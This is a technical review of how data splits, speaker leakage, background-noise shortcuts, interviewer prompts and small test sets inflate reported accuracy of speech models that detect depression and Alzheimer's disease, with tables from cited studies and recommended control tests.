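A model's score depends on how researchers divide the recordings into training and test sets, as well as on the measure they choose. Several teams have isolated the effect of the division by keeping the corpus and model the same and changing only whose speech is in the training set. In one experiment, a depression model classified 98% of test segments correctly when its training data included other speech by the same people, and 59% when it did not.

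### How one voice ends up in both sets

Clinical corpora have few speakers but long recordings, so researchers often cut each interview into short segments and treat every segment as a separate example. Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, joined every five consecutive utterances by a DAIC-WOZ participant into one segment, which produced 6,545 segments from 189 people, or about 35 each. All of a person's segments have the same label because it comes from that person's PHQ-8 score.

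Suppose a team shuffles these segments and puts 80% of them in the training set. A typical participant then has about 28 segments in training and 7 in the test set. A classifier can label those 7 correctly just by detecting that they sound like the other 28. The similarity could come from the voice, the microphone or the room, since all 35 segments come from one session.

In Alzheimer's corpora, leakage often comes from repeat visits. *Dementia Insights* (2025) counts 243 Pitt picture descriptions from 99 controls and 309 from 194 people with dementia. Controls average 2.5 recordings each and patients 1.6, so a random split by recording would inflate a model's accuracy more for controls than for patients. Recognising a voice can also mislead a model, because some speakers received a different diagnosis at a later visit. *Separating Content from Speaker Identity in Speech* (2022) notes these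 changes, but its experiments still treat each recording as a separate speaker.

In the Mandarin corpus NCMMSC 2021, one person supplied 47 of the 79 Alzheimer's recordings and 25 others supplied the rest, according to *Exploiting Pre-Trained ASR Models for Alzheimer's Disease Recognition Through Spontaneous Speech* (2021). After a random split of the recordings, a model that recognised only this person's voice could correctly label about 60% of the Alzheimer's test recordings.

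### One test set, with and without familiar speakers

Yeh and colleagues built two training sets of equal size. They divided the DAIC-WOZ participants at random into groups of 151 and 38, then split the segments from each of the 38 people into two halves. One half, 714 segments in total, served as the test set for both training sets. The first training set held all 5,117 segments from the other 151 people. For the second, the researchers replaced 714 of those segments with the other half of the 38 people's segments. Each test speaker contributed an average of about 19 segments to the second training set, fewer than the 28 that an ordinary 80:20 shuffle of the segments would provide.

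They tested three kinds of model:

- wav2vec 2.0 with a linear classifier
- XLS-R, a multilingual relative of wav2vec 2.0, combined with a standard set of acoustic measurements
- wav2vec 2.0 with a weighted mix of all its layers

In some versions they froze the foundation model, and in others they fine-tuned it, so training also adjusted its parameters. They trained each version with and without an adversarial method intended to remove the speaker's identity. The table gives each version's accuracy and, in the last column, how often it identified the speaker when the training and test data shared speakers. All figures are percentages.

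| Model | Foundation model | Adversarial training | Accuracy, new speakers | Accuracy, familiar speakers | Speaker identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, linear | Frozen | No | 54.1 | 76.8 | 95.9 |
| | Frozen | Yes | 57.6 | 75.9 | 93.8 |
| | Fine-tuned | No | **58.7** | **97.7** | 91.0 |
| | Fine-tuned | Yes | 62.4 | 94.8 | 67.3 |
| XLS-R with acoustic measurements | Frozen | No | 57.3 | 62.3 | 8.3 |
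| | Frozen | Yes | 59.4 | 67.1 | 6.2 |
| | Fine-tuned | No | 58.7 | 67.0 | 4.6 |
| | Fine-tuned | Yes | 54.8 | 54.8 | 10.4 |
| wav2vec 2.0, all layers | Frozen | No | 64.5 | 76.3 | 96.2 |
| | Frozen | Yes | 55.9 | 79.6 | 89.4 |
| | Fine-tuned | No | 70.3 | 98.3 | 95.0 |
| | Fine-tuned | Yes | 66.6 | 96.5 | 88.7 |

The largest gap is 39 points, for the fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 with a linear classifier (97.65% against 58.74%). The second figure is only four points better than giving every segment the more common label. One version of XLS-R scored 54.76% in both conditions, with an F1 of 0.7077. Giving every segment the same label would produce exactly those scores if 391 of the 714 segments had that label. Accuracy is the safer measure here because several of the published macro F1 scores exceed the same model's accuracy, which is impossible under the usual formula.

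The speaker-identification scores support the explanation that the models recognise people. Every model with a depression accuracy above 90% identified the speaker at least 67% of the time, compared with 2.6% by chance for 38 speakers. But the frozen wav2vec 2.0 identified 96% of speakers and reached only 77% accuracy on depression. Its embeddings clearly carry identity, but a single linear boundary probably cannot sort so many voices into the right two groups. Fine-tuning can rearrange the embeddings so that a linear boundary separates the groups. The XLS-R models are weaker evidence because they were poor at both tasks, which could mean that they trained badly.

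In adversarial training, a second classifier is trained to identify the speaker from the embedding, and the main model is trained to make that harder. The benefit was limited. In the fine-tuned linear model, adversarial training cut speaker-identification accuracy from 91% to 67%, still about 25 times chance, while accuracy on familiar speakers stayed at 95%. On new speakers, it raised accuracy by two to four points in three of the six comparisons and lowered it by four to nine points in the other three.

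All of these results depend on one random group of 38 people. If a model tends to be right or wrong about all of a person's segments, the margin of error on 58.7% is about 15 points either way, so the true figure could be chance level or above 70%. The group also seems unusual, since at least 45% of its segments come from depressed participants, who make up 30% of the corpus. A different draw could change the scores on new speakers and the ranking of the models, but it's unlikely to remove a 39-point gap measured on the same test segments. Accuracy also rose with overlap in every comparison except the one where the model gave a single label.

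Yeh and colleagues describe the overlapping condition as "repeated diagnosis", in which a clinic already has earlier recordings of the patient. DAIC-WOZ represents this situation poorly because each participant gave only one interview, so the label cannot change between the training half and the test half. A real follow-up would need to detect whether the patient had become better or worse, but a model that recognised the patient would repeat the earlier label.

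### Leakage in other corpora

Pattanayak, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech*, found a similar effect with a much simpler classifier. They fed embeddings from the sixth layer of a frozen WavLM model to logistic regression and relaxed their protocol in steps. F1 here is for the depressed class.

| Protocol | E-DAIC, F1 | E-DAIC, AUC | MODMA, F1 | MODMA, AUC |
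|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each speaker on one side only | 0.481 | 0.643 | 0.628 | 0.706 |
| Same, but test data used in scaling the features | 0.481 | 0.643 | 0.628 | 0.706 |
| Segments split at random | 0.747 | 0.888 | 0.856 | 0.933 |

An F1 of 0.628 on MODMA is barely better than the score of about 0.61 from labelling everyone depressed, since 23 of the 52 speakers are. The AUC of 0.706 suggests some real ability to rank new speakers by likelihood of depression, and leakage between the training and test sets raised it to 0.933.

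The researchers attribute the whole increase to speaker identity, but their three-second segments each overlap the next by half. A random split therefore puts some of the same audio in both the training and test sets, and their experiment does not separate the effect of this shared audio from the effect of recognising a voice.

The size of the increase is also uncertain. Elsewhere, the paper gives different leak-free F1 scores for the same layer and classifier, 0.638 on E-DAIC and 0.463 on MODMA, and does not explain the difference. Measured from those scores, leakage would have added 0.11 in English and 0.39 in Mandarin, instead of 0.27 and 0.23.

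A leak can have little effect on accuracy when few people have the condition. In *The Illusion of Detection*, Sha, Qualter and colleagues (2026) used recordings of people reading the same passage aloud, from a US collection in which 13% of participants screened positive for depression. They cut each recording in half and labelled each second half by a vote of the five most similar first halves. When only other people's first halves could vote, accuracy was 65% and sensitivity 42%, averaged over 50 runs. When the person's own first half could also vote, accuracy rose only to 67%, but sensitivity rose to 60%. This was a mild leak, because a person's own first half had at most one of the five votes.

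The problem also affects predictions of severity. In *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026) predicted symptom scores for 42 people with Parkinson's disease from about 140 voice recordings each. The model explained about 10% of the variation in scores when recordings were split at random between the training and test sets, but it did slightly worse than giving everyone the average score when all of a person's recordings were kept in the same set.

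### Why leaked scaling did so little

Scaling puts all features on a common scale by subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Calculating these statistics from the training and test data together is technically a leak, but it changed Pattanayak and colleagues' F1 scores by less than 0.001. The effect is small because a corpus-wide mean contains no labels and almost no information about any one speaker.

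Selecting features by how well they separate patients from controls uses the labels, so if researchers do it on the whole corpus before dividing it, the test labels influence the model. In a dataset of 59 blood samples with 22,277 gene measurements each, Datta and Miranda Soberanis found that selecting features this way before dividing the data raised the AUC from 0.711 to 0.998. Selecting measurements by how much they varied, which does not use the labels, had no such effect.

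In *Transcript-Free Lightweight Detection of Alzheimer's Disease from Spontaneous Speech*, Gholijani Farahani and Bastanfard (2026) obtained an average AUC of 0.674 on new speakers, using 99 acoustic features from 176 Pitt recordings. With the 20 features that ranked highest on the full dataset, the average was 0.719. They warn that the second figure may be too optimistic and do not base their main conclusions on it. Some of the gain could be real, since a smaller set of features can suit a small corpus, but measuring how much would require selecting the features within each training set.

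### How many people a test needs

A small test set gives imprecise results even when its speakers are kept out of the training data. In *Toward Corpus Size Requirements for Training and Evaluating Depression Risk Models* (2025), researchers at Ellipsis Health, a company that develops voice-based mental health screening, used more than 65,000 labelled spoken responses to measure the effect of corpus size. They combined five training sizes, from 200 to 51,000 responses, with six test sizes, from 200 to 7,000. For each of the 30 combinations, they paired each of five random training samples with each of five random test samples, giving 25 runs. Test sets below 1,000 responses gave noisy results even when the training set was large, and stable results required at least 2,000 training responses.

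A corpus of 50 to 300 people falls far short of both numbers if each person counts once. The experiment counted responses, not people, so the thresholds don't apply exactly, but a standard approximation for AUC leads to a similar conclusion. If 30% of speakers are depressed and a model's true AUC is 0.75, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.04 with 1,000 test speakers and ±0.08 with 200. Testing on a fifth of a 300-person corpus means 60 speakers and a margin of ±0.14. With a 50-person corpus, a fifth is 10 speakers, and the margin of ±0.37 is too wide to distinguish an excellent model from a useless one.

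Cutting interviews into segments does not solve this problem, because it adds no speakers. Pattanayak and colleagues' test set has 2,394 MODMA segments, well above the 1,000-response threshold, but they come from ten people. Five of the ten are depressed, so missing one lowers the share of depressed speakers found by 20 percentage points.

### One fixed partition or many

The choice of test speakers alone can change a score substantially. Gholijani Farahani and Bastanfard divided their recordings 30 times, never putting the same speaker in both the training and test sets. The AUC averaged 0.674, with a standard deviation of 0.091. The one split they present in detail had an AUC of 0.742, so reporting only that split would have made the results look clearly better. In Sha and colleagues' nearest-neighbour experiment, accuracy ranged from 50% to 76% across the 50 runs.

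An official partition suits comparisons between models because every team uses the same split, whether it happens to be easy or hard. But unless the test set is large, a model's score on it poorly estimates how well the model would do on other people.

Repeated splits and cross-validation average over many divisions, but they estimate something slightly different. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, distinguish two kinds of error:

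Err_XY = E[loss on a new case | training data X, Y]  and  Err = E[Err_XY].

Err_XY is the expected error of the model trained on the data at hand. Err is the average error of models trained on many samples of the same size. For ordinary linear regression, cross-validation provably estimates Err better than it estimates Err_XY. A clinic deploying a particular model needs Err_XY, while a researcher comparing methods usually wants Err.

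Cross-validation also makes results look more certain than they are. Each case is used for both training and testing, so the errors in different folds are correlated, and the usual formula for confidence intervals doesn't account for this correlation. Bates and colleagues simulated 90 cases with 1,000 features, similar in size to the 108 ADReSS training recordings with a 1,024-number embedding. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and they needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach the intended rate.

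The greater danger is choosing features or settings with the same data that produce the score. Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, trained classifiers on random noise, where the true accuracy is 50%. When they developed the model on all the data and then cross-validated it, accuracy was well above 50% in small samples, and some bias remained with 1,000 cases. Nested cross-validation removed the bias. Its outer loop sets aside some cases for testing, and its inner loop chooses features and settings using only the rest. A simple training and test split was also unbiased, though it tests on fewer cases.

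Nesting takes computing time, and Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer point out in their guide *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) that it may add little when researchers fix the whole method in advance and have a large, untouched test set.

Baygin and colleagues also stress that repeating a split cannot correct for dividing the data at the wrong level. A hundred random divisions of segments would give a stable average, but each would still leak data from the same people between the training and test sets. Datta and Miranda Soberanis found that shuffling the rows before using GroupKFold, a common tool for keeping each person's data together, does not produce new partitions, so a team may unknowingly average over the same partition ten times.

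### When a self-made partition is better

Researchers sometimes have to divide the data themselves. MODMA has no official partition, and an experiment on leakage needs its own partition by design. ADReSSo has an official partition, but *Impact of automatic speech recognition quality on Alzheimer's disease detection* (2026) relies mainly on repeated cross-validation of the 166 training recordings because the organisers do not release the test labels for local scoring. A team that wants to compare methods rather than claim a place in a ranking may also prefer cross-validation because it tests on every speaker.

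Researchers who draw their own partition should publish the list of speakers in each set, as Pattanayak and colleagues did, so that others can repeat the test. They should also use the test set as little as possible. *Speaker-Aware Temporal Aggregation Strategies on Segment Representations for Depression Detection* (2026) divides participants 60:20:20 and uses the test set once for each configuration.

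Corpus makers can offer most of the advantages of both approaches by publishing a set of folds instead of one test set. The depression corpus in *Multimodal Domain Generalization for Depression Detection* (2026) comes with five folds, and no speaker appears in more than one. Every team can then test on all participants using the same divisions. The labels are public, though, so teams can still gradually fit their methods to the corpus.

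*Beyond Binary* (2026), a study of cognitive scores, guards against that by combining nested cross-validation with a separate test group. The researchers chose the final settings by majority vote across the folds, retrained the model on all the development data and tested it on the held-out participants. This is probably the best design for a corpus of several hundred speakers. With only 50 speakers, the held-out group would be too small to tell a good model from a bad one, so repeated grouped cross-validation, with model selection nested inside it, is the better use of the data.

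## Experiments that take away the patient's speech

Researchers can look for shortcuts such as background noise, which testing on new speakers does not expose, by removing the patient's speech. They train a model to predict the patient's diagnosis from only the silent stretches of each recording, or from only the interviewer's side of the conversation. If the model still predicts the diagnosis, it must be using something other than the patient's voice and words. Often that is background noise or a scripted question, but it can also be a real effect of the illness, such as long pauses.

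### Silence in the Pitt corpus

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Liu and colleagues used one picture description from each of 168 patients and 99 controls, so no speaker could be in both the training and test sets. They kept only the silences, joined those from each recording into one piece, and fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 on the first 35 seconds of each piece. In five-fold cross-validation, the model classified 98.9% of the pieces correctly.

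They did the same with a Mandarin corpus from a Shanghai hospital and with ADReSS and ADReSSo, whose organisers had already removed noise from the Pitt recordings. Then they applied their own noise reduction to the original Pitt files. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Corpus | Full recording | Silence only |
|---|---|---|
| Pitt, original files | 97.2 | **98.9** |
| Pitt, after noise reduction | 82.0 | 63.1 |
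| ADReSS | 80.7 | 56.7 |
| ADReSSo | 77.7 | 61.3 |
| Mandarin, original files | 81.0 | 57.3 |
| Mandarin, after noise reduction | 80.7 | 58.8 |

After noise reduction, the silences gave no better accuracy than labelling everyone a patient, which would be correct for about 63% of the Pitt speakers in this experiment. On the Mandarin corpus, noise reduction barely changed the accuracy on full recordings, which suggests that it does not remove signs of the disease. The fall in accuracy from 97.2% to 82.0% on full Pitt recordings is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much the background noise had raised it.

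The shortcut does not require a large foundation model. A conventional classifier using 6,373 standard acoustic measurements scored 87.6% on the Pitt silences and 55.5% on the Mandarin ones.

Liu and colleagues also trained a model on the speech of patients and controls and tested it on the interviewer's voice. It predicted the interviewee's diagnosis with 83.1% accuracy on Pitt and 64.1% on the Mandarin corpus. The Pitt figure is harder to interpret than the silence result because the researchers do not say whether they excluded training sessions from the test. If they did not, the model could have matched the background noise to a session whose label it had already learned.

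These results cast doubt on high scores from the original Pitt files, such as the 94.2% accuracy that Liu and colleagues cite from an earlier study. FEND's best weighted F1 on Pitt, 84.3, is close to the accuracy after noise reduction. Dong and colleagues may have used the cleaned files that TalkBank now distributes, or their frozen models may have been less able to use the noise.

### What cleaning leaves behind

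The silence result for ADReSS is 85 correct out of 150, with a 95% interval of 49% to 64%, so it could be due to chance. For ADReSSo it is 144 out of 235, with an interval of 55% to 67%, which suggests that a weak cue remained after the organisers' cleaning.

*The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer's Speech Datasets* (2024) reports a similar result with a different method. The researchers trained small neural networks on the non-speech parts of 158 ADReSSo training recordings and repeated the cross-validation with 50 random seeds. The average AUC reached 0.66, and neither the organisers' noise removal nor the researchers' own consistently lowered it.

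They traced part of the cue to file compression. Sixteen of the control recordings had a constant bit rate, while the other controls and all the patients had a variable one. Suppose a model identified those 16 controls perfectly and guessed about everyone else. With 77 controls, its AUC would be

16/77 + ½ × 61/77 = 0.60.

Bit rate alone therefore cannot explain an AUC of 0.66. It may not even contribute the full 0.10 above chance. The clearest difference was between 14 and 16 kHz, but the researchers had reduced the sampling rate to 16 kHz, which removes everything above 8 kHz. To detect the bit rate, the models would have needed fainter traces at lower frequencies.

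The same researchers found a stronger cue in a Chilean corpus of 21 patients and 18 controls, where the non-speech audio gave an average AUC of up to 0.75. Ten of the controls, but none of the patients, had files in a compressed format. By the same calculation, recognising that format would give an AUC of about 0.78, enough to explain the result. Leftover speech is an unlikely explanation, since the AUC was similar when annotators marked the speech by hand. Evening out the volume before removing noise brought the AUC closer to chance.

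### Silence in depression interviews

Jouaiti and Ma repeated the experiment in September 2026 on five clinical corpora, including E-DAIC. They trained the same type of classifier on the first second of each recording, on the silences and on the full recording. In 84% of the E-DAIC interviews, nobody speaks during the first second. The table gives the weighted F1 for depression with three kinds of acoustic features: two standard sets of measurements (ComParE and eGeMAPS) and wav2vec 2.0 embeddings.

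| Features | Noise reduction | First second | Silence | Full recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComParE | No | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| ComParE | Yes | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| eGeMAPS | No | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| eGeMAPS | Yes | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | No | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | Yes | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Jouaiti and Ma argue that a model using signs of depression should do better with a full interview than with silence. Models often don't, so they suspect the models use recording conditions. But this argument works only if the models score well on the full recordings. Labelling everyone not depressed would score about 0.66 on this corpus, and guessing at random in the corpus's proportions of depressed and non-depressed people would score about 0.64.

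Equal scores for silence and speech may therefore mean that neither carried much usable signal. The scores of 0.74 and 0.75 are only slightly better evidence, because the test group has about 55 people and its class balance is unknown. If 45 of the 55 were not depressed, labelling everyone as not depressed would score 0.74, the same as wav2vec 2.0 scored in all three conditions without noise reduction.

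The scores for the first second and the full recording are also identical in five of the six rows, which would rarely happen by coincidence. The classifier may have made the same predictions from both, or a processing error may have given it the same audio both times.

UCLASS, a corpus of stuttered speech, has no healthy speakers, so Jouaiti and Ma predicted whether each recording came from a clinic or from University College London. Silence alone gave a weighted F1 of 0.89, compared with 0.85 for full recordings. Silence can therefore contain clues to where a recording was made, but the result does not show that E-DAIC models use such clues to predict depression.

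### How an interviewer's questions reveal the label

In interviews, the shortcut can be in the words instead of the sound. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, compared text models trained only on the prompts of Ellie, the animated interviewer, with models trained only on the participants' answers. They used two types of model: a Longformer, which is a language model built for long documents, and a graph convolutional network (GCN), which learns from links between interviews and the words in them.

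On the 35 validation interviews, the Longformer had a macro F1 of 0.84 from Ellie's prompts and 0.72 from the participants' answers. The GCN scored 0.88 and 0.85. Since 12 participants were depressed and 23 were not, these scores mean that the Longformer classified 30 people correctly from the prompts and 26 from the answers, while the GCN classified 31 and 30 correctly. These differences are too small to establish that the prompts are more informative than the answers. But from the prompts alone, both models did much better than labelling everyone not depressed, which would be right for 23 people.

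Ellie's prompts contain information about the label because the person controlling her responded to what participants said. Ellie could ask anyone, "have you been diagnosed with depression". If the answer was yes, she asked how long ago, whether the person still went to therapy and, if not, why they had stopped. A transcript of only Ellie's side still includes these follow-up questions, so it reveals the answer.

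In one interview examined by Burdisso and colleagues, the GCN relied on four questions from the same part of the conversation as the question about diagnosis, which it ignored. Across the corpus, the words it associated with depression were concentrated in one part of the interview, usually after the midpoint. When the researchers trained the prompt-only Longformer on the second half of each interview, its score stayed at 0.84, but with the first half it fell to 0.60. The model that used participants' answers varied much less, scoring 0.67 with the first half and 0.73 with the second.

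Watawana and colleagues, from the same group, extended the comparison to Androids and E-DAIC and also used held-out test sets. The table shows macro F1.

| Corpus and data | Longformer, participant | Longformer, interviewer | GCN, participant | GCN, interviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Androids, cross-validation | 0.79 | **0.98** | 0.93 | **0.97** |
| E-DAIC, validation | **0.67** | 0.65 | 0.70 | **0.74** |
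| DAIC-WOZ, validation | 0.71 | **0.73** | 0.85 | **0.88** |
| DAIC-WOZ, test | **0.68** | 0.53 | 0.59 | **0.62** |

On DAIC-WOZ, both GCN scores are 0.26 lower on the test set than on the validation set. The researchers chose each model's settings by its validation score, which probably explains much of the drop. The prompt-only Longformer scores 0.53 on the test set, little better than guessing, and even its validation score is lower than the 0.84 reported in 2024. A model can use the follow-up questions in DAIC-WOZ as a shortcut, but a validation score of 0.88 overstates how well this works on new interviews. On the E-DAIC test set, where software runs the interviewer, the Longformer scored 0.56 from the prompts and 0.40 from the answers. Automating the interviewer does not remove the problem if the software also chooses questions based on earlier answers.

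The Androids result is surprising because the interviewer was supposed to say as little as possible. The GCN relied on questions about family, work and how the participant had spent the past week. One possible explanation is that interviewers asked patients and controls different questions, perhaps because they knew or guessed who was a patient.

Transcription errors are another possibility. For Androids and E-DAIC, Watawana and colleagues treated all the audio between a participant's utterances as the interviewer's speech and transcribed it automatically. In one E-DAIC excerpt, the interviewer's transcript includes "Thanks for watching!", the kind of phrase speech recognisers sometimes invent when nobody is speaking. The supposed interviewer text may therefore also reflect how often the participant fell silent, which could be a real sign of depression.

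### Sex and recording site

In DAIC-WOZ, sex predicts the label in the training set but not in the test set. The test-set counts below come from *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), and the other counts come from *Gender Bias in Depression Detection Using Audio Features*. The last column shows the performance of a rule that flags every woman and no man.

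| Set | Women depressed | Men depressed | Balanced accuracy of flagging all women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 17 of 44 | 14 of 63 | 59.7% |
| Validation | 7 of 19 | 5 of 16 | 53.1% |
| Test | 7 of 24 | 7 of 23 | 49.2% |

Sex is therefore a weak shortcut on the validation set and useless on the test set. It can still cause unequal errors, because a model that associates female voices with depression will tend to flag more healthy women and miss more depressed men.

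In *Gender Bias in Depression Detection*, Bailey and Plumbley tested this by balancing the training data. They kept 14 interviews for each combination of sex and label and retrained DepAudioNet, a neural network that uses spectrograms. Its average F1 on the validation set fell from 0.627 to 0.539 with one training setting and from 0.634 to 0.549 with another. Most of the loss came from poorer detection of depressed women. For networks trained on the raw waveform, F1 changed by only −0.03 to +0.02.

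Some of DepAudioNet's performance loss probably has other causes, because predicting depression from sex alone improves balanced accuracy by only three points on these 35 people, and the new training set contained different interviews. Even so, the official test set is a better check for this bias than the validation set, because its rates of depression among men and women are nearly equal.

The recording site is a concern in CPSD, the French corpus of autistic and other children. The makers' description, Ringeval, Demouy and colleagues (2011), *CPSD*, places the recordings in two hospital psychiatry departments in Paris, but that does not establish that the diagnosed and typically developing children were recorded in the same rooms with the same microphones. The 2013 challenge balanced its sets by age and sex, which would not correct for a difference between rooms.

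Bone, Chaspari and colleagues (2013), in *Classifying language-related developmental disorders from speech cues*, suggested that that year's challenge data might contain confounds. FEND's best weighted F1 on CPSD, 95.9, is high enough to justify checking for them. A silence test would be difficult because the recordings average only 1.5 seconds. Comparing the two groups' background sound in longer, unedited recordings would be more informative, if the makers kept them.

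### When silence and questions reflect illness

A silence test can also pick up real signs of illness. Gholijani Farahani and Bastanfard cite a study in which silent pauses of more than two seconds were more common in mild dementia than in healthy ageing, and more common still in moderate dementia. They also cite evidence that the pattern of pauses can improve classification. A model trained on silences with their original timing could use these signs legitimately.

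The result on Pitt depended on the background sound in the silences, not on the length of the pauses. Liu and colleagues joined the silences together, which hides the length of each pause. The total amount of silence might still have affected the length of the joined piece, but accuracy fell to 63.1% after noise reduction, which does not shorten silences.

An interviewer's behaviour can also reflect the participant's illness. Someone with dementia may need more encouragement to keep describing a picture, and an interviewer may speak more slowly or loudly to them. Ellie's follow-up questions depend on facts about the participant. A clinician would ask about a previous diagnosis and take the answer into account.

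Whether such a cue is a shortcut depends on how the model will be used. If a screening service conducts the same interview with the same rules for follow-up questions, the prompts will be available and may be useful. But the service could ask about previous diagnoses more cheaply on a simple form, and the cue would fail for people with unrecognised depression, whom screening is meant to find. The cue would also disappear if participants described their week in a voice message instead of being interviewed. Relying on background noise from a particular room can't be justified by how the model will be used.

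Like a previous diagnosis, sex carries real information about risk. Hu and colleagues note that depression is about twice as common in women as in men, and Ferrer and colleagues caution that some correlations in medical data reflect such real differences between groups. A service could openly include sex as a risk factor, but it should not present that information as something the model detected in the voice.

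### Control tests

Researchers can distinguish many shortcuts from signs of illness by changing one source of information at a time.

| Test | How to read the result |
|---|---|
| Join the silences, cut them to equal length and train on their sound | Success points to recording conditions, because pause timing is gone |
| Train on the timing of pauses alone, without any audio | Success is compatible with a real sign, if interviewers and equipment were the same for both groups |
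| Train on file format, recording site, age and sex, without any speech | A score close to the speech model's suggests that speech may add little |
| Remove noise and retrain on silence and on full recordings | A large fall in both points to background noise |
| Train on the interviewer and the participant separately, then remove follow-up questions | A fall after the removal shows that the questions were revealing earlier answers |
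| Add noise or echo to test recordings without retraining | Changed predictions show that the model is sensitive to recording conditions |

As the E-DAIC scores show, every result needs a confidence interval and a comparison with a rule that gives everyone the same label. *A Toolkit for Detecting Spurious Correlations in Speech Datasets* (Gauder, Riera and colleagues, 2026) provides public software for the silence test, which checks whether non-speech regions predict the label better than chance.

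A corpus may still contain shortcuts even if a classifier cannot predict the diagnosis from silence. *The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer's Speech Datasets* points out that a difference between microphones may be easier to detect while someone is talking. For corpora with uneven recording conditions, it recommends using transcripts or manually derived features, or collecting new recordings under strict control. Transcripts avoid background noise, but researchers still have to remove the interviewer's words or check what they reveal.

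In *Beyond Decodability*, Kopar, Koudounas and colleagues (2026) added noise to ADReSSo recordings without removing the speech, then counted how many predictions changed. They used four noise levels, from 20 decibels quieter than the speech to equally loud. With full recordings and embeddings from the first layer of HuBERT-Large, noise changed up to 51% of predictions, while artificial echo changed 8%. The 51% does not apply to their best classifier, which used the twelfth layer and had a balanced accuracy of 87% in cross-validation.

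The original recordings of patients and controls did not differ significantly in noise level, so similar average noise in two groups is not enough to show that a model is robust. But the experiment does not prove that the classifier had used noise as a shortcut. Loud noise also hides speech, so it could change the predictions even of a model that relied on real signs of Alzheimer's disease.

The silence-only results are harder to explain by hidden speech. Mild noise changed about as many predictions as severe noise, and mostly moved people from the patient class to the control class. Kopar and colleagues also shifted the model's internal representations in the direction that noise had moved them, which changed up to 42% of predictions. Shifting the representations the opposite way reversed the effect on the risk score.

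They also found a possible shortcut in echo. In the ADReSSo training set, a standard measure of reverberation averaged 8.1 for patients and 5.9 for controls, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. In the test set, the averages were 5.8 and 6.9, and the difference was not significant. A model that associated higher values with Alzheimer's disease would benefit in cross-validation on the training set but not on the official test set.

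## Training on one Alzheimer's corpus and testing on another

A model that relies on one clinic's echo or background noise should fail on recordings from another clinic. In *Why Alzheimer's Speech Screening Fails to Generalize*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on three of four corpora and tested them on the fourth, holding out each corpus in turn. Their text model had an average AUC of 0.769, but on one corpus its AUC was 0.520, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

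### Four corpora, each held out in turn

The four corpora contain 1,561 recordings, reportedly from 663 speakers. Lu and colleagues label three corpora as Mandarin (NCMMSC 2021, TAUKADIAL and Chou) and one as English (Pitt). The models had to separate healthy speakers from a "cognitive risk" group, which merges Alzheimer's disease, MCI and other impairments. In Chou and TAUKADIAL this group includes only people with MCI, while in Pitt most have dementia. Severity therefore differs between corpora, as do the task and sometimes the language.

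The researchers fed embeddings from frozen foundation models to logistic regression. They used only the three training corpora to scale the features, choose markers, fit the classifier and set thresholds. They averaged the risk scores of each person's recordings before calculating the AUC, so that each person counted once.

The table shows the AUC for each held-out corpus. XLM-R is a multilingual text model. GroupDRO is a training method that gives more weight to whichever training corpus the model currently performs worst on.

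| Held-out corpus | Speakers | wav2vec 2.0 (speech, 12th layer) | XLM-R (text) | XLM-R with GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCMMSC 2021 | 116 | 0.462 | 0.520 | 0.504 |
| Pitt | 291 | 0.502 | 0.739 | 0.735 |
| TAUKADIAL | 169 | 0.835 | about 0.85 | 0.857 |
| Chou | 87 | 0.955 | 0.968 | 0.969 |
| Mean | | 0.688 | 0.769 | 0.766 |

Shared speakers probably inflate the scores for TAUKADIAL and Chou. The "Mandarin" TAUKADIAL data have 507 recordings, as many as the whole bilingual corpus, which has 261 in Chinese and 246 in English according to its organisers, Luz and colleagues. Chou is the Mandarin half of TAUKADIAL and also has 261 recordings. If Lu and colleagues used the full set, the training data included every Chou speaker when they tested on Chou, and about half of the TAUKADIAL speakers when they tested on TAUKADIAL. They added the corpus name to each speaker's ID, so the same person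 would have had a different ID in each corpus.

The scores also suggest overlap. *Cross-Linguistic Acoustic Biomarkers of Cognitive Impairment Across Interactive and Single-Speaker Speech Tasks* reports an AUC of only 0.67 for acoustic features when both training and testing used Chou, so it would be surprising if a speech model trained on other people reached 0.955. Without the duplicates, the study has about 576 speakers, and the text model's average AUC on the two corpora with no known overlap is 0.63.

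Few cross-corpus studies report the worst score as well as the average. The worst score is useful because a clinic uses a model in only one setting. But it can only stay the same or fall as researchers add corpora, and a small corpus is more likely to produce an extreme score by chance. On NCMMSC, the text model's 95% interval was 0.407 to 0.627. The most informative report gives the score and interval for every corpus, as well as the worst score.

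### Markers that change direction

Lu and colleagues also examined 70 interpretable markers, such as the share of pronouns and the average length of pauses. For each marker m and corpus c, they calculated the standardised difference between the two groups:

d(m, c) = (mean in risk group − mean in healthy group) / standard deviation within the corpus.

A marker has a direction conflict if this difference is negative in at least one corpus and positive in at least one other:

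conflict(m) = 1 if min over c of d(m, c) < 0 and max over c of d(m, c) > 0; otherwise 0.

By this definition, 59 of the 70 markers conflict. The silence ratio, for example, is lower in the risk group than in the healthy group in NCMMSC but higher in the other three corpora. The risk group speaks more characters per second than the healthy group in NCMMSC and Pitt, but fewer in TAUKADIAL and Chou. A rule that more silence means more risk would therefore be wrong for NCMMSC. That corpus mixes picture description with word fluency tests and conversation, so its silences may have different causes.

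The count of 59 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test counts any change of sign, however small. If a coin toss decided each marker's direction in each of the four corpora, the directions would conflict for seven markers in eight, or about 61 of the 70. Allowing for the speakers shared by TAUKADIAL and Chou lowers the expected number to roughly 57. Markers with no relation to impairment would therefore produce about as many conflicts as Lu and colleagues found.

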